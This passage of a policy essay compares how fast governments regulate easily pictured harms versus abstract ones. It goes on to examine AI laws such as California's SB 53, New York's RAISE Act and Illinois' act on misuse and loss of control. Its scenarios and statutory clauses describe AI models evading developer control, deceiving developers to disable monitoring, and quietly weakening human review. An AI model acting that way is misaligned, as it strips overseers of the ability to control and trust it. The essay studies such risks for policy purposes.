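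A cascade may also never start. The same evidence can lead to strict regulation or none, depending on whether public discussion begins to reinforce itself, which may be why the French widely accept nuclear power and many Americans fear it. This suggests that a risk without visible victims will be neglected for a long time, with some chance of sudden alarm. According to Kuran and Sunstein, unknown victims, delayed effects and a lack of past accidents all make people more willing to accept a risk. A full loss of control over AI has all three traits, which could offset the dread we would expect from the psychometric surveys.

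The theory describes a plausible process, but its examples can't show how common that process is, because Kuran and Sunstein chose cases where they thought the government had overreacted. They accept that the same process can also draw attention to a serious problem that people have neglected.

TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, and many people suspected a bomb or a missile. A White House commission proposed new security measures within 45 days, and President Clinton signed most of them into law within another month. Kuran and Sunstein report signs that officials did not believe the terrorism theory but felt unable to dismiss it in public. In 2000, after their paper appeared, investigators concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded, probably because of an electrical short circuit. The Federal Aviation Administration did not issue its main rule on making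 fuel tanks less flammable until 2008.

The crash was equally vivid in both cases, but the familiar villain led to a law in less than three months, while the faulty wiring led to a rule after 12 years. The rule also took longer because investigators had to find the fault and engineers had to develop an affordable way to keep fuel vapour from igniting.

### Laws that followed visible harm

In autumn 1937, the Massengill company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors already used safely as a tablet. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and the company had not tested the mixture for safety because no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the medicine only because the label said "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. A bill to replace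 the drug law of 1906 had been stuck in Congress since 1933. After the deaths, legislators added a requirement that manufacturers show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and President Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938.

Thalidomide had a less direct effect. Doctors in West Germany and many other countries gave the sedative to pregnant women from the late 1950s, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. The United States had few victims because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over high prices, and by June 1962 his colleagues had weakened his bill. In July the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story, and newspapers published pictures of the affected children. Congress then passed a stronger bill, which President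 Kennedy signed in October.

The best-known clause of the 1962 law requires manufacturers to prove that a drug works. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, but it harmed unborn children. Other clauses, such as tighter control of drug trials, addressed that harm more directly, but much of the law came from proposals made before the disaster. Kingdon's theory would lead us to expect this, since a disaster may determine when a law passes while earlier drafts determine much of what it contains.

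Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, is usually described as another case of visible harm, though the harm was disputed throughout. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled an old canal there with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, then sold the land to the local school board for $1. Houses and a school were built afterwards. In 1976 heavy rain made the canal overflow, and local newspapers reported children with burns, sickening smells and black sludge. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements, but the EPA did not consider them threatening.

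In Kuran and Sunstein's account, the alarm grew after Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, read the newspaper stories in June 1978 and began going door to door. That August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and sought to move pregnant women and children under two, which led other residents to ask why it was safe for them to stay. Governor Hugh Carey, who faced a close election, agreed to relocate 239 families. Gibbs's group later took a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol, which she described as "a way of keeping us in the news." Studies in 1979 and 1980 reported miscarriages and damaged chromosomes. Other scientists later discredited the studies, but anyone who questioned them at the time risked being accused of helping a cover-up.

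In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years for cleaning up waste sites. The EPA had been drafting such a law before Love Canal became national news, so a proposal was again ready. Kuran and Sunstein thought no one had proved that the site was ever a significant risk to anyone. That now looks too confident, because a follow-up study by Austin and colleagues (2011) found about 40 per cent more premature births than expected among children born in the area before the evacuation, although the estimate was imprecise. Congress acted before anyone had established how much harm the site had done. Residents could see and smell that something was wrong, they had sick children, and they knew which company had buried the waste.

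### Harm that is hard to trace

Scientists began measuring the rise of carbon dioxide in the air in 1958. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the amount of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992 that set no binding cuts in emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding cuts for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. The first federal limits on greenhouse gases from American cars came in 2010.

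The psychologist Elke Weber argued in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) that living through a danger produces fear, which moves people to act, while learning about it from descriptions and statistics tends to leave them calm. Few people in rich countries had knowingly experienced climate change, since a slow trend is hard to notice among ordinary changes in the weather. Weber also argued that people have a limited capacity for worry, so more concern about one danger may reduce concern about another. Hoes and Gilardi found no such short-term trade-off between AI risks in their headline experiments.

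If Weber is right, support for action should grow as more people live through floods and heatwaves. Howe and colleagues (2019) reviewed the studies of this question and found mixed results. A simpler explanation for the delay is that cutting emissions meant changing how whole economies produced energy, and the industries that would lose money were large and well organised. Those obstacles would have remained even if the danger had been easy to picture.

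Murray and colleagues (2022) estimated that resistant bacteria directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. Few of the dead are recognisable as victims of antibiotic resistance, because families usually hear that a relative died of pneumonia or an infected wound. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, tried to make the danger concrete in his 1945 Nobel lecture. He imagined a Mr X who treats a sore throat with too little penicillin and so breeds resistant bacteria, which then kill his wife.

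Fleming's story had a culprit and a victim, and Britain restricted penicillin to prescription use in 1947, partly out of concern about resistance. Farmers' use of antibiotics had no single culprit like Fleming's Mr X. Farmers gave healthy animals low doses to make them grow faster, and resistant bacteria could then reach people by routes that were difficult to trace. In 1977 the FDA proposed to withdraw approval for most such uses of penicillin and tetracyclines, but it never held hearings on the proposals and dropped them in 2011. American farmers stopped using medically important antibiotics for growth only in 2017, after drug companies agreed to change their labels. The contrast fits the idea that a danger is regulated sooner when it has an identifiable wrongdoer, but farmers and drug companies also had money at stake and resisted the change. Britain restricted some of these uses as early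 as 1971, on the advice of an expert committee, so the American delay was not inevitable.

### A treaty against an invisible harm

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the strongest counterexample to the idea that governments act only on dangers people can see. Ozone in the upper atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise and destroy this ozone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed any such loss.

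In March 1985, governments signed a framework convention in Vienna and agreed to start work on a protocol with actual limits. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station in October had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. NASA published satellite maps of the loss, and people began to call it a "hole" in the ozone layer. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol, which aimed to halve the use of the main CFCs by 1999.

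Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, denied in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the Antarctic ozone hole had driven the talks. Scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused it, and the negotiators relied on models of the global ozone layer. Conclusive measurements from research aircraft came out two weeks after the signing. Karen Litfin replied in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that negotiators who knew about the hole were more willing to accept strict precautions, whether or not they discussed it officially.

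Litfin is probably right that the ozone hole had some influence, since it is hard to believe that officials could ignore such news. But the spray-can ban and the Vienna convention came before it, so the image can't explain why governments first acted. Its effect is easier to see after scientists had confirmed the cause, when governments agreed in 1990 to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 moved the deadline up to 1996.

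The sociologist Sheldon Ungar (2000) suggested that the public understood the ozone problem more easily than climate change because people already knew from films and video games that a hole in a protective shield lets dangerous rays through. The ozone hole is a region of very thin ozone rather than a literal hole, but the picture is roughly right. Spray cans also gave consumers a familiar product to stop buying.

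The remedy was cheap as well. Manufacturers could replace CFCs in most spray cans with other gases or simple pumps. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986, when it was already looking for substitutes. The American government estimated that the treaty would cost the country tens of billions of dollars and bring benefits worth trillions. Those estimates were very uncertain, but they made the treaty easy to defend to people who didn't find the danger frightening.

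### Rules before any accident

Biologists who warned about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different species, feared that a bacterium carrying tumour-virus genes might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned this principle into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them.

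No accident had happened, and nobody could estimate the danger confidently. The people who understood the risk best raised it themselves, and NIH could make its rules a condition of funding without asking Congress. The precautions delayed some research but did not threaten the field. Many of the scientists also hoped to avoid stricter rules from outside. The public could already picture the danger, because *The Andromeda Strain*, a film about a lethal microbe, had come out in 1971.

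The guidelines did not bind private companies, and Congress never made them law. Legislators introduced several bills in 1977, when public alarm was high, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed. NIH began to relax its rules in the late 1970s as experiments continued without harm. Asilomar shows that a funding agency can act early on an unproven danger, but it is little evidence of whether a legislature would.

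### What let the exceptions through

Four conditions could explain why rules came early for the ozone layer and recombinant DNA: a measurable sign of danger, agreement among experts, a cheap remedy and a ready image of the danger. The table compares these two cases with the two slow ones, using rough judgments about the period before the first American restriction.

| Danger | Measurable sign | Expert agreement | Cheap remedy | Available image | First US restriction |
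|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | None observed | Partial | Yes, for spray cans | Spray can; the "hole" came later | 1978, 4 years after the warning |
| Recombinant DNA | None | On caution, less on the size of the danger | Yes | Escaped germ | 1976, 2 years after the warning |
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide and temperature | Broad by the 1990s | No | Weak at first | 2010, 31 years after the 1979 estimate |
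| Antibiotics for animal growth | Resistant bacteria | Broad, with disputes over the size of the effect | Fairly, but farmers and drug companies resisted | Weak | 2017, by agreement, 40 years after the FDA's proposal |

Measurement explains less than one might expect about why some dangers were regulated faster than others. Both fast cases began without it, while the two slow ones had decades of data. Measurement mattered later for ozone, when Antarctic readings gave governments grounds to turn a partial cut into a complete ban. Expert agreement doesn't explain the difference well either, since climate scientists largely agreed long before Congress or the EPA set any limits.

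Both fast cases had a cheap remedy and a vivid image, so these four examples can't fully separate the effects of the two. Climate change suggests that the image matters less than the cost. By the 2000s it had melting glaciers, stranded polar bears and a successful documentary, but strict limits remained difficult to pass because they were still expensive. The image may still decide which of two affordable measures a government adopts first. The two fast cases were also easier because few people had to change what they did. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and one agency paid for much of the research on recombinant DNA.

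Frontier AI also has few producers, and some of the warnings about loss of control come from the people who build the models, just as the warnings at Asilomar came from biologists in the field. But the biologists asked for safer laboratories and a delay to some experiments. The stricter proposals for AI, such as a halt to training more capable models, would cost the companies far more, and there is no cheap substitute.

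## How often do policy documents address misuse, and how often loss of control?

High costs and a weak public image could explain why governments neglect loss of control, but only if they do neglect it. A few selected laws could support either view, so a fairer test is to assess a large set of documents using the same questions and count the answers. Researchers have done this for the US federal government and, with a different method, for twenty jurisdictions elsewhere, and the two counts differ.

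### What counts as coverage

Hung and colleagues took their 684 federal documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards maintained by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The set includes bills, statutes, executive orders and agency documents whose last major step, such as proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. AGORA covers documents that deal directly with AI and usually excludes general laws, even those that apply to AI.

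Some of the documents are very narrow. One is a section of a flood-forecasting act that deals with research fellowships and mentions AI as a possible research priority, yet it counts as much as a major executive order in the percentages. Nobody would expect such a section to discuss bioweapons or an AI takeover, so a low percentage for any one risk proves little. Comparisons between risks are more useful, because irrelevant documents lower all the percentages.

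The scores come from a mapping project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which sorts AI risks into 24 types. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave each document a score for each type:

- 1 if the document does not mention the risk
- 2 if it gives the risk a few sentences at most and describes no specific measures
- 3 if it sets out clear measures or procedures, usually in a paragraph or more

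The document has to address the risk itself. A description of an oversight board, for example, counts as coverage of "governance failure" only if it explains how the oversight might fail.

Hung and colleagues derive two measures from these scores:

breadth = documents scoring 2 or 3 / all 684 documents

depth = documents scoring 3 / documents scoring 2 or 3

Breadth is the share of documents that mention a risk, and depth is the share of those documents that also include specific measures for it. Multiplying the two gives the share of all documents that include specific measures for the risk.

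The classifier is the weakest part of the method. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the researchers first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. Six documents is a small test for a model that then made more than 16,000 judgments about the federal documents alone. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, warns that the model tends to mark a risk as covered when a document only contains language about governance. The Initiative is relying on spot-checks until it completes a systematic validation.

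### Misuse and misalignment in the federal documents

Of the 24 types, the closest to loss of control is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" (misalignment). Its definition includes systems that use deception to seek power or that spread copies of themselves. The closest to the pathogen story is "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". The table gives figures for these two types and some others.

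| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Breadth | Documents with specific measures | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16.3% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 62 | 38.8% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 130 | 19.0% | 50 | 38.5% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
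| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
| Toxic content | 38 | 5.6% | 17 | 44.7% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 | 5.3% |
| Power centralization | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 4.8% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |

About three times as many documents mention cyberattacks and weapons as mention misaligned AI. Nearly five times as many set out specific measures, with 48 documents (7.0 per cent of the total) doing so for cyberattacks and weapons and 10 (1.5 per cent) for misaligned AI. Most of this gap arises because more documents mention cyberattacks and weapons in the first place. Documents that mention them are only about 1.6 times as likely to include specific measures as documents that mention misaligned AI.

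The difference in depth also depends on only a few scores. If the classifier had given a 3 to six more of the 38 documents on misalignment, the two risks would have had almost the same depth, whereas closing the gap in breadth would take another 74 documents. It is therefore safer to conclude that federal documents seldom address misalignment at all than that they treat it superficially when they do.

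The figure for weapons may be wrong, because an appendix to the study gives the weapons category the definition of the fraud category, and vice versa. If the names are misplaced and the definitions are right, 160 documents mention weapons and cyberattacks, and 62 of them include specific measures. One hint of this is that only 20 per cent of the documents listed under fraud mention the finance sector, which is odd for documents about fraud but unsurprising for documents about weapons. Correcting this error would widen the gap between misuse and misalignment, so the comparison would still hold.

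Misuse also has more categories than misalignment, including fraud and disinformation. At least 160 documents mention some form of misuse, because one of its categories has that many. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some documents twice.

Some discussion of loss of control probably falls outside the misalignment category. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-replication, whether the harm comes from a malicious person, a misaligned system or a malfunction. It appears in 123 documents, 40 of them with specific measures. Loss of human agency, which includes people handing over important decisions to AI, appears in 64 documents. The totals don't show how many of these documents discuss loss of control. If a large share do, the subject gets considerably more attention than the figure of 38 suggests.

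The rest of the table only partly fits the idea of legible risks. Toxic content, misalignment and environmental harm each appear in 38 documents, but 17 of those on toxic content include specific measures, compared with 10 on misalignment and 2 on environmental harm. Toxic content includes sexual images of children, which are easy to picture and already illegal. But one of the most frequently mentioned risks is an AI race, which is fairly abstract. The difficulty of understanding how an AI system reaches its decisions isn't vivid either, yet 72 of the 163 documents that mention it include specific measures, a larger share than for weapons.

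### What the federal count leaves out

Hung and colleagues count both laws in force and bills that Congress never passed, so the ten documents with specific measures against misalignment may contain few or no binding rules. The totals also combine six years of documents, so they don't show which risk Congress or the agencies took up first.

Classifier errors could make the reported gap either too narrow or too wide. If the classifier adds false mentions of every risk at a similar rate, they make up a larger share of the 38 documents on misalignment than of the 112 on weapons, and the true gap is wider than reported. But many federal documents contain the word "security", and the classifier may be more likely to produce false mentions of cyberattacks in them than of misaligned AI.

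Leaving out general laws probably makes misuse look less regulated than it is. Making a biological weapon and breaking into a computer were crimes long before chatbots existed. Rules on product safety and liability might apply to a misaligned system, but few older laws were written for anything like one. Competition law, however, already deals with part of the problem of power centralization.

Depth measures whether a document describes procedures, which may be unworkable or useless. A risk that few AI documents address may also be under reasonable control through other means. Hung and colleagues make both points and describe their results as a measure of attention. Their data end on 20 January 2026, before that year's incidents gave officials new reasons to write about loss of control.

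### Do experts rank the risks the same way?

Governments would have good reason to write more about weapons if weapons were a much greater danger. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the same 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

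For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. In the "business as usual" scenario, where governments and companies take no further precautions against AI risks, the experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe was 21.0 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks and 18.0 per cent for power centralization. For misalignment, the study reports that cost-effective precautions would lower the average estimate by 8 points to 9 per cent, which implies about 17 per cent without them.

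These estimates are close together and have wide 95 per cent intervals, from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent for weapons and from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent for power centralization. The experts did not see weapons as a clearly greater danger than the other two, let alone three times greater.

If the number of federal documents mentioning each risk were proportional to the experts' probability estimates, then, given the 112 that mention weapons, about 91 would mention misalignment and 96 would mention power centralization. The actual numbers are 38 and 21. For specific measures, the same calculation gives 39 and 41 documents, but the actual numbers are 10 and 1. Coverage of power centralization is therefore further out of line with expert opinion than coverage of misalignment, although attention need not be proportional to probability, since some risks need more law than others.

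Only one federal document in six years set out specific measures against the risk category that combines concentration of power with an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Competition law explains some of this neglect, and the category is rather mixed. Still, concentration of power is easy to picture, so the neglect fits poorly with the idea that such risks get the most attention.

A government might also write less about misalignment because it thinks little can be done about it, but the experts did not seem to share that view. They expected cost-effective precautions to lower the probability of catastrophe by 9 percentage points for weapons, 8 for misalignment and 7 for power centralization. Saeri and colleagues caution that these reductions do not directly measure how easy each risk is to control, because a risk with a higher starting probability has more room to fall.

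The probabilities deserve some scepticism. The experts study AI risks for a living, and some of them volunteered. They rated only the risks in their own fields, which people often enter because they are worried about those risks. In earlier research, specialists gave extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. The definition of catastrophe is also broad enough to include a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. These problems make the absolute figures doubtful, but they matter less for comparing the three risks because they affect all of them.

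The order changed a little when all the experts could choose the three risks that concerned them most from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the choices of 26.8 per cent, and power centralization was among those of 23.5 per cent. Misalignment was not among the five most common choices. Experts outside the field may find misalignment harder to picture, as politicians supposedly do, or they may have considered the arguments for it and found them weaker.

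### Twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China

The federal pattern does not hold everywhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that have no developer of frontier models but still matter in AI policy, including the European Union, Britain, Japan, India and Brazil. It counts 382 provisions, each roughly one section of a law or guideline, in 101 instruments adopted or published by 30 July 2026. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law.

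Among the provisions on assessing large-scale risks, 21 name cyber risks, 11 name loss of control, 11 name CBRN uplift, and 5 name concentration of power. CBRN uplift is help from AI that makes someone more able to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapons.

European Union rules contribute a good deal to the tie. Five of the 11 provisions in each group come from EU instruments and apply before a model's release. A set of rules that lists both dangers adds equally to both totals, so the tie is weaker evidence of a worldwide pattern than it looks. Schwab and colleagues also searched specifically for these two dangers and included a whole instrument if it had a provision on either one. This method treats the two alike, but it may have lowered the relative count for concentration of power.

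Prohibitions address loss of control more often than weapons. Of 127 prohibitions, one concerns CBRN weapons and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities, while loss of control accounts for more than half of the prohibitions in the areas where harm could be most severe. Nearly three quarters of those, however, come from the United Arab Emirates, where Schwab and colleagues found only two binding provisions on any subject. They also left out defence and national security, where many rules on weapons would be. And a country that already bans biological weapons has little need for a separate ban covering the use of AI.

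The provisions on testing are a better comparison, because older criminal law does not require anyone to test an AI model. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating AI systems or checking claims about them. Two call for tests of uplift, one in an EU code of practice and the other in the British AI Security Institute's account of its methods. Four call for tests of whether people can stop or override a system, three in New South Wales, Australia, and one in India. These numbers are very small, but there is no sign in them that governments outside the United States test for misuse and neglect control.

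The choice of documents may partly explain why the two counts disagree. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored 21 prominent policy documents, chosen partly for their relevance to frontier AI, on 29 types of risk. Scores ran from 0, for a risk the document ignores, to 3, for provisions backed by enforcement. "Alignment and control" had the highest average score of the eight groups of risks, and economic and societal risks had almost no coverage. The EU AI Act scored 1.3 on alignment and control and 0.5 on security and conflict.

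One person chose and scored these instruments, and some of them are companies' own safety rules, which raised the average for alignment. The result is still compatible with the federal count, because a few prominent texts on frontier AI can discuss loss of control at length while hundreds of ordinary bills, on subjects such as flood research or training for government buyers, never mention it. Counting every document equally then makes the subject look more neglected than it is in the texts that matter most to AI developers. But even in those texts, the average score for alignment and control was only 1.04, and a score of 1 means that the instrument mentions the risk but provides no measures against it.

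## What do statutes say about misuse and about loss of control?

This section compares the texts of the laws, because document counts don't show what each law requires people to do about each danger. Legislators dealt with sexual deepfakes long before loss of control. But the laws written for frontier models cover bioweapons and loss of control in the same definitions, with the same starting dates, and in a few places require more of companies on loss of control.

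### Deepfakes came first

The word "deepfake" dates from late 2017, when a Reddit user posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. Within two years, three American states had laws on deepfakes. In July 2019, Virginia extended its ban on sharing intimate images without consent to cover falsified images, with a penalty of up to a year in jail. That September, it became a crime in Texas to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to harm a candidate or influence the result. In October, California passed two laws. One let people sue over sexual deepfakes, and the other restricted deceptive videos of candidates in the 60 days before an election.

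Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May 2025. The act sets a prison term of up to two years for knowingly publishing an intimate image of an adult without consent, whether real or made with AI, and up to three years for an image of a minor. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the bill after the case of Elliston Berry, a Texan who was 14 when a classmate circulated fake nude pictures of her. The European Union has since added to its AI Act a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

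These laws were fairly easy to write. One image of one person is enough to break most of them, and drafters took much of the wording from older laws on intimate images. The laws also responded to harm that people had already suffered, so frontier-model laws are a better test of whether risks that are easy to picture are regulated sooner.

### One definition in three parts

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

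Those duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must be doing at least one of the following:

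- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- acting with no meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The words "foreseeable and material" and the casualty and damage figures all come before the list, so they apply equally to every item in it.

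In practice, the foreseeability requirement might still favour companies more on loss of control. A developer could argue that the risk is unforeseeable because nobody can describe the steps a model would take to evade control, but this argument looks weak. The definition requires the risk to be foreseeable, not the exact route, and American courts usually treat the kind of harm in negligence cases similarly. The legislature also listed loss of control, along with hacking and biological attacks, among its reasons for passing the law, so a company would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

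The single-incident requirement is a greater obstacle. Releasing a pathogen in a railway station is clearly one incident. But if copies of a model weaken human review through hundreds of small changes over several months, a court would have to decide whether the eventual harm came from one incident or many.

Other limits mainly narrow the coverage of misuse. The definition excludes information publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, which helps a company whose chatbot explained something already in a textbook. It covers a cyberattack only when the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. That probably excludes an attack on a hospital in which a criminal directs the model step by step, but may include one in which the criminal starts an agent and leaves it to work alone.

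The CBRN clause is therefore the only one written mainly for human wrongdoers. The clause on evading control can apply even if no person does anything wrong. That clause would be hard to explain if legislators could regulate only the dangers they found easy to picture.

### What a company has to report

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

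| Reportable incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal | Death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

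Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. The casualty figures for the second kind of incident come from the definition of catastrophic risk.

These rules are stricter for loss of control than for weapons. If the police arrested the man in the pathogen scenario after the chatbot had helped him for months, but before he released anything, SB 53 would probably not require the company to report the case, because none of the four kinds of incident clearly applies. If a model lied to its developer to disable a monitoring system, the company might have to report that even if nobody was hurt.

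But the deception clause has several limits. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, which rules out much of the evidence that Uuk and colleagues graded. The model must deceive its own developer, so lying to an outsider is not enough. The deception must also increase catastrophic risk, so the tests of foreseeability and large-scale harm apply again. A model that openly disobeyed its developer without injuring anyone would fall outside the clause.

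SB 53 also leaves "loss of control" undefined. Stix and colleagues list it among several recent texts that address the subject, including a federal bill and the EU's Code of Practice, but they found no agreed definition. A company and the state could therefore reasonably disagree about whether an injury resulted from loss of control or from an ordinary software fault.

Large developers must also publish a frontier safety framework that covers ten topics, most of which apply to any catastrophic risk. One concerns a company's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Companies must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In the scenario about the model that weakens human review, this duty would apply long before anyone was hurt, but it would help only if the company noticed the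 problem.

The requirements are modest for both risks. Each company chooses its own capability thresholds, and the law does not forbid the release of a dangerous model if the company's framework allows it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the size limit.

### What changed after the veto

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), in August 2024. Its definition of "critical harm" covered mass casualties from CBRN weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered casualties or damage on that scale caused by a model acting under limited human oversight, if a human who did the same thing would commit a crime requiring intent, recklessness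 or gross negligence. A final clause covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

None of these clauses mentioned a model evading control. The closest was the clause on crimes, which is awkward to apply to a machine. If a model altered hospital software to pass a test and 60 patients died, a court would have to ask what a human who did the same thing would have intended. The bill's findings named weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons, but not loss of control.

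Legislators had been warned that loss of control of autonomous systems could lead to human extinction. The warning came in a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, which opened the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). But the bill defined critical harm largely in terms of crime and property damage.

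But the bill's practical duties dealt quite directly with control. Before training a model, developers had to be able to shut down the training and every copy of the model under their control. They had to report when a model acted without a user's request or its weights escaped, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The bill also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. If a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the first fine could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million.

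Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings. This objection applied equally to misuse and loss of control.

SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no shutdown duty, no ban on release and much lower fines, but it is more explicit about loss of control, with a separate clause on evading control. Cost may explain this, because an extra clause in a definition costs companies little, while a ban on release could cost them a great deal. The trade group TechNet opposed even this milder bill unless it was amended, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

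### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required developers to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The same test applied to unauthorised use of a frontier model, a form of misuse. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Willkie, 2025).

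Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the resulting compromise, which used much of the California text but kept several of New York's own provisions. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

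The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same three-part definition of catastrophic risk and the same four reportable incidents as SB 53. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and fines are limited to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amendments removed the clauses on unrequested behaviour and unauthorised use. The deception clause remains as a narrower early warning of loss of control, but the amended text has no early warning of misuse.

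Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Act repeats the same definitions and sets the same maximum fines as New York's law. From January 2028, large developers must publish their frameworks and pay for an independent audit each year. The auditor checks whether a company has met the Act's framework and disclosure requirements, which include following its own framework. An auditor could therefore catch a company that skipped a promised test for deception, but might find little wrong at a company whose framework promised very little.

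Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as using the same core template, so together they should count as little more evidence than a single decision. Legislators in New York and Illinois were willing to accept California's clause on evading control, but they might not have written one themselves. California passed further AI laws in September 2026, after that year's incidents.

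### The EU: from a recital to a code

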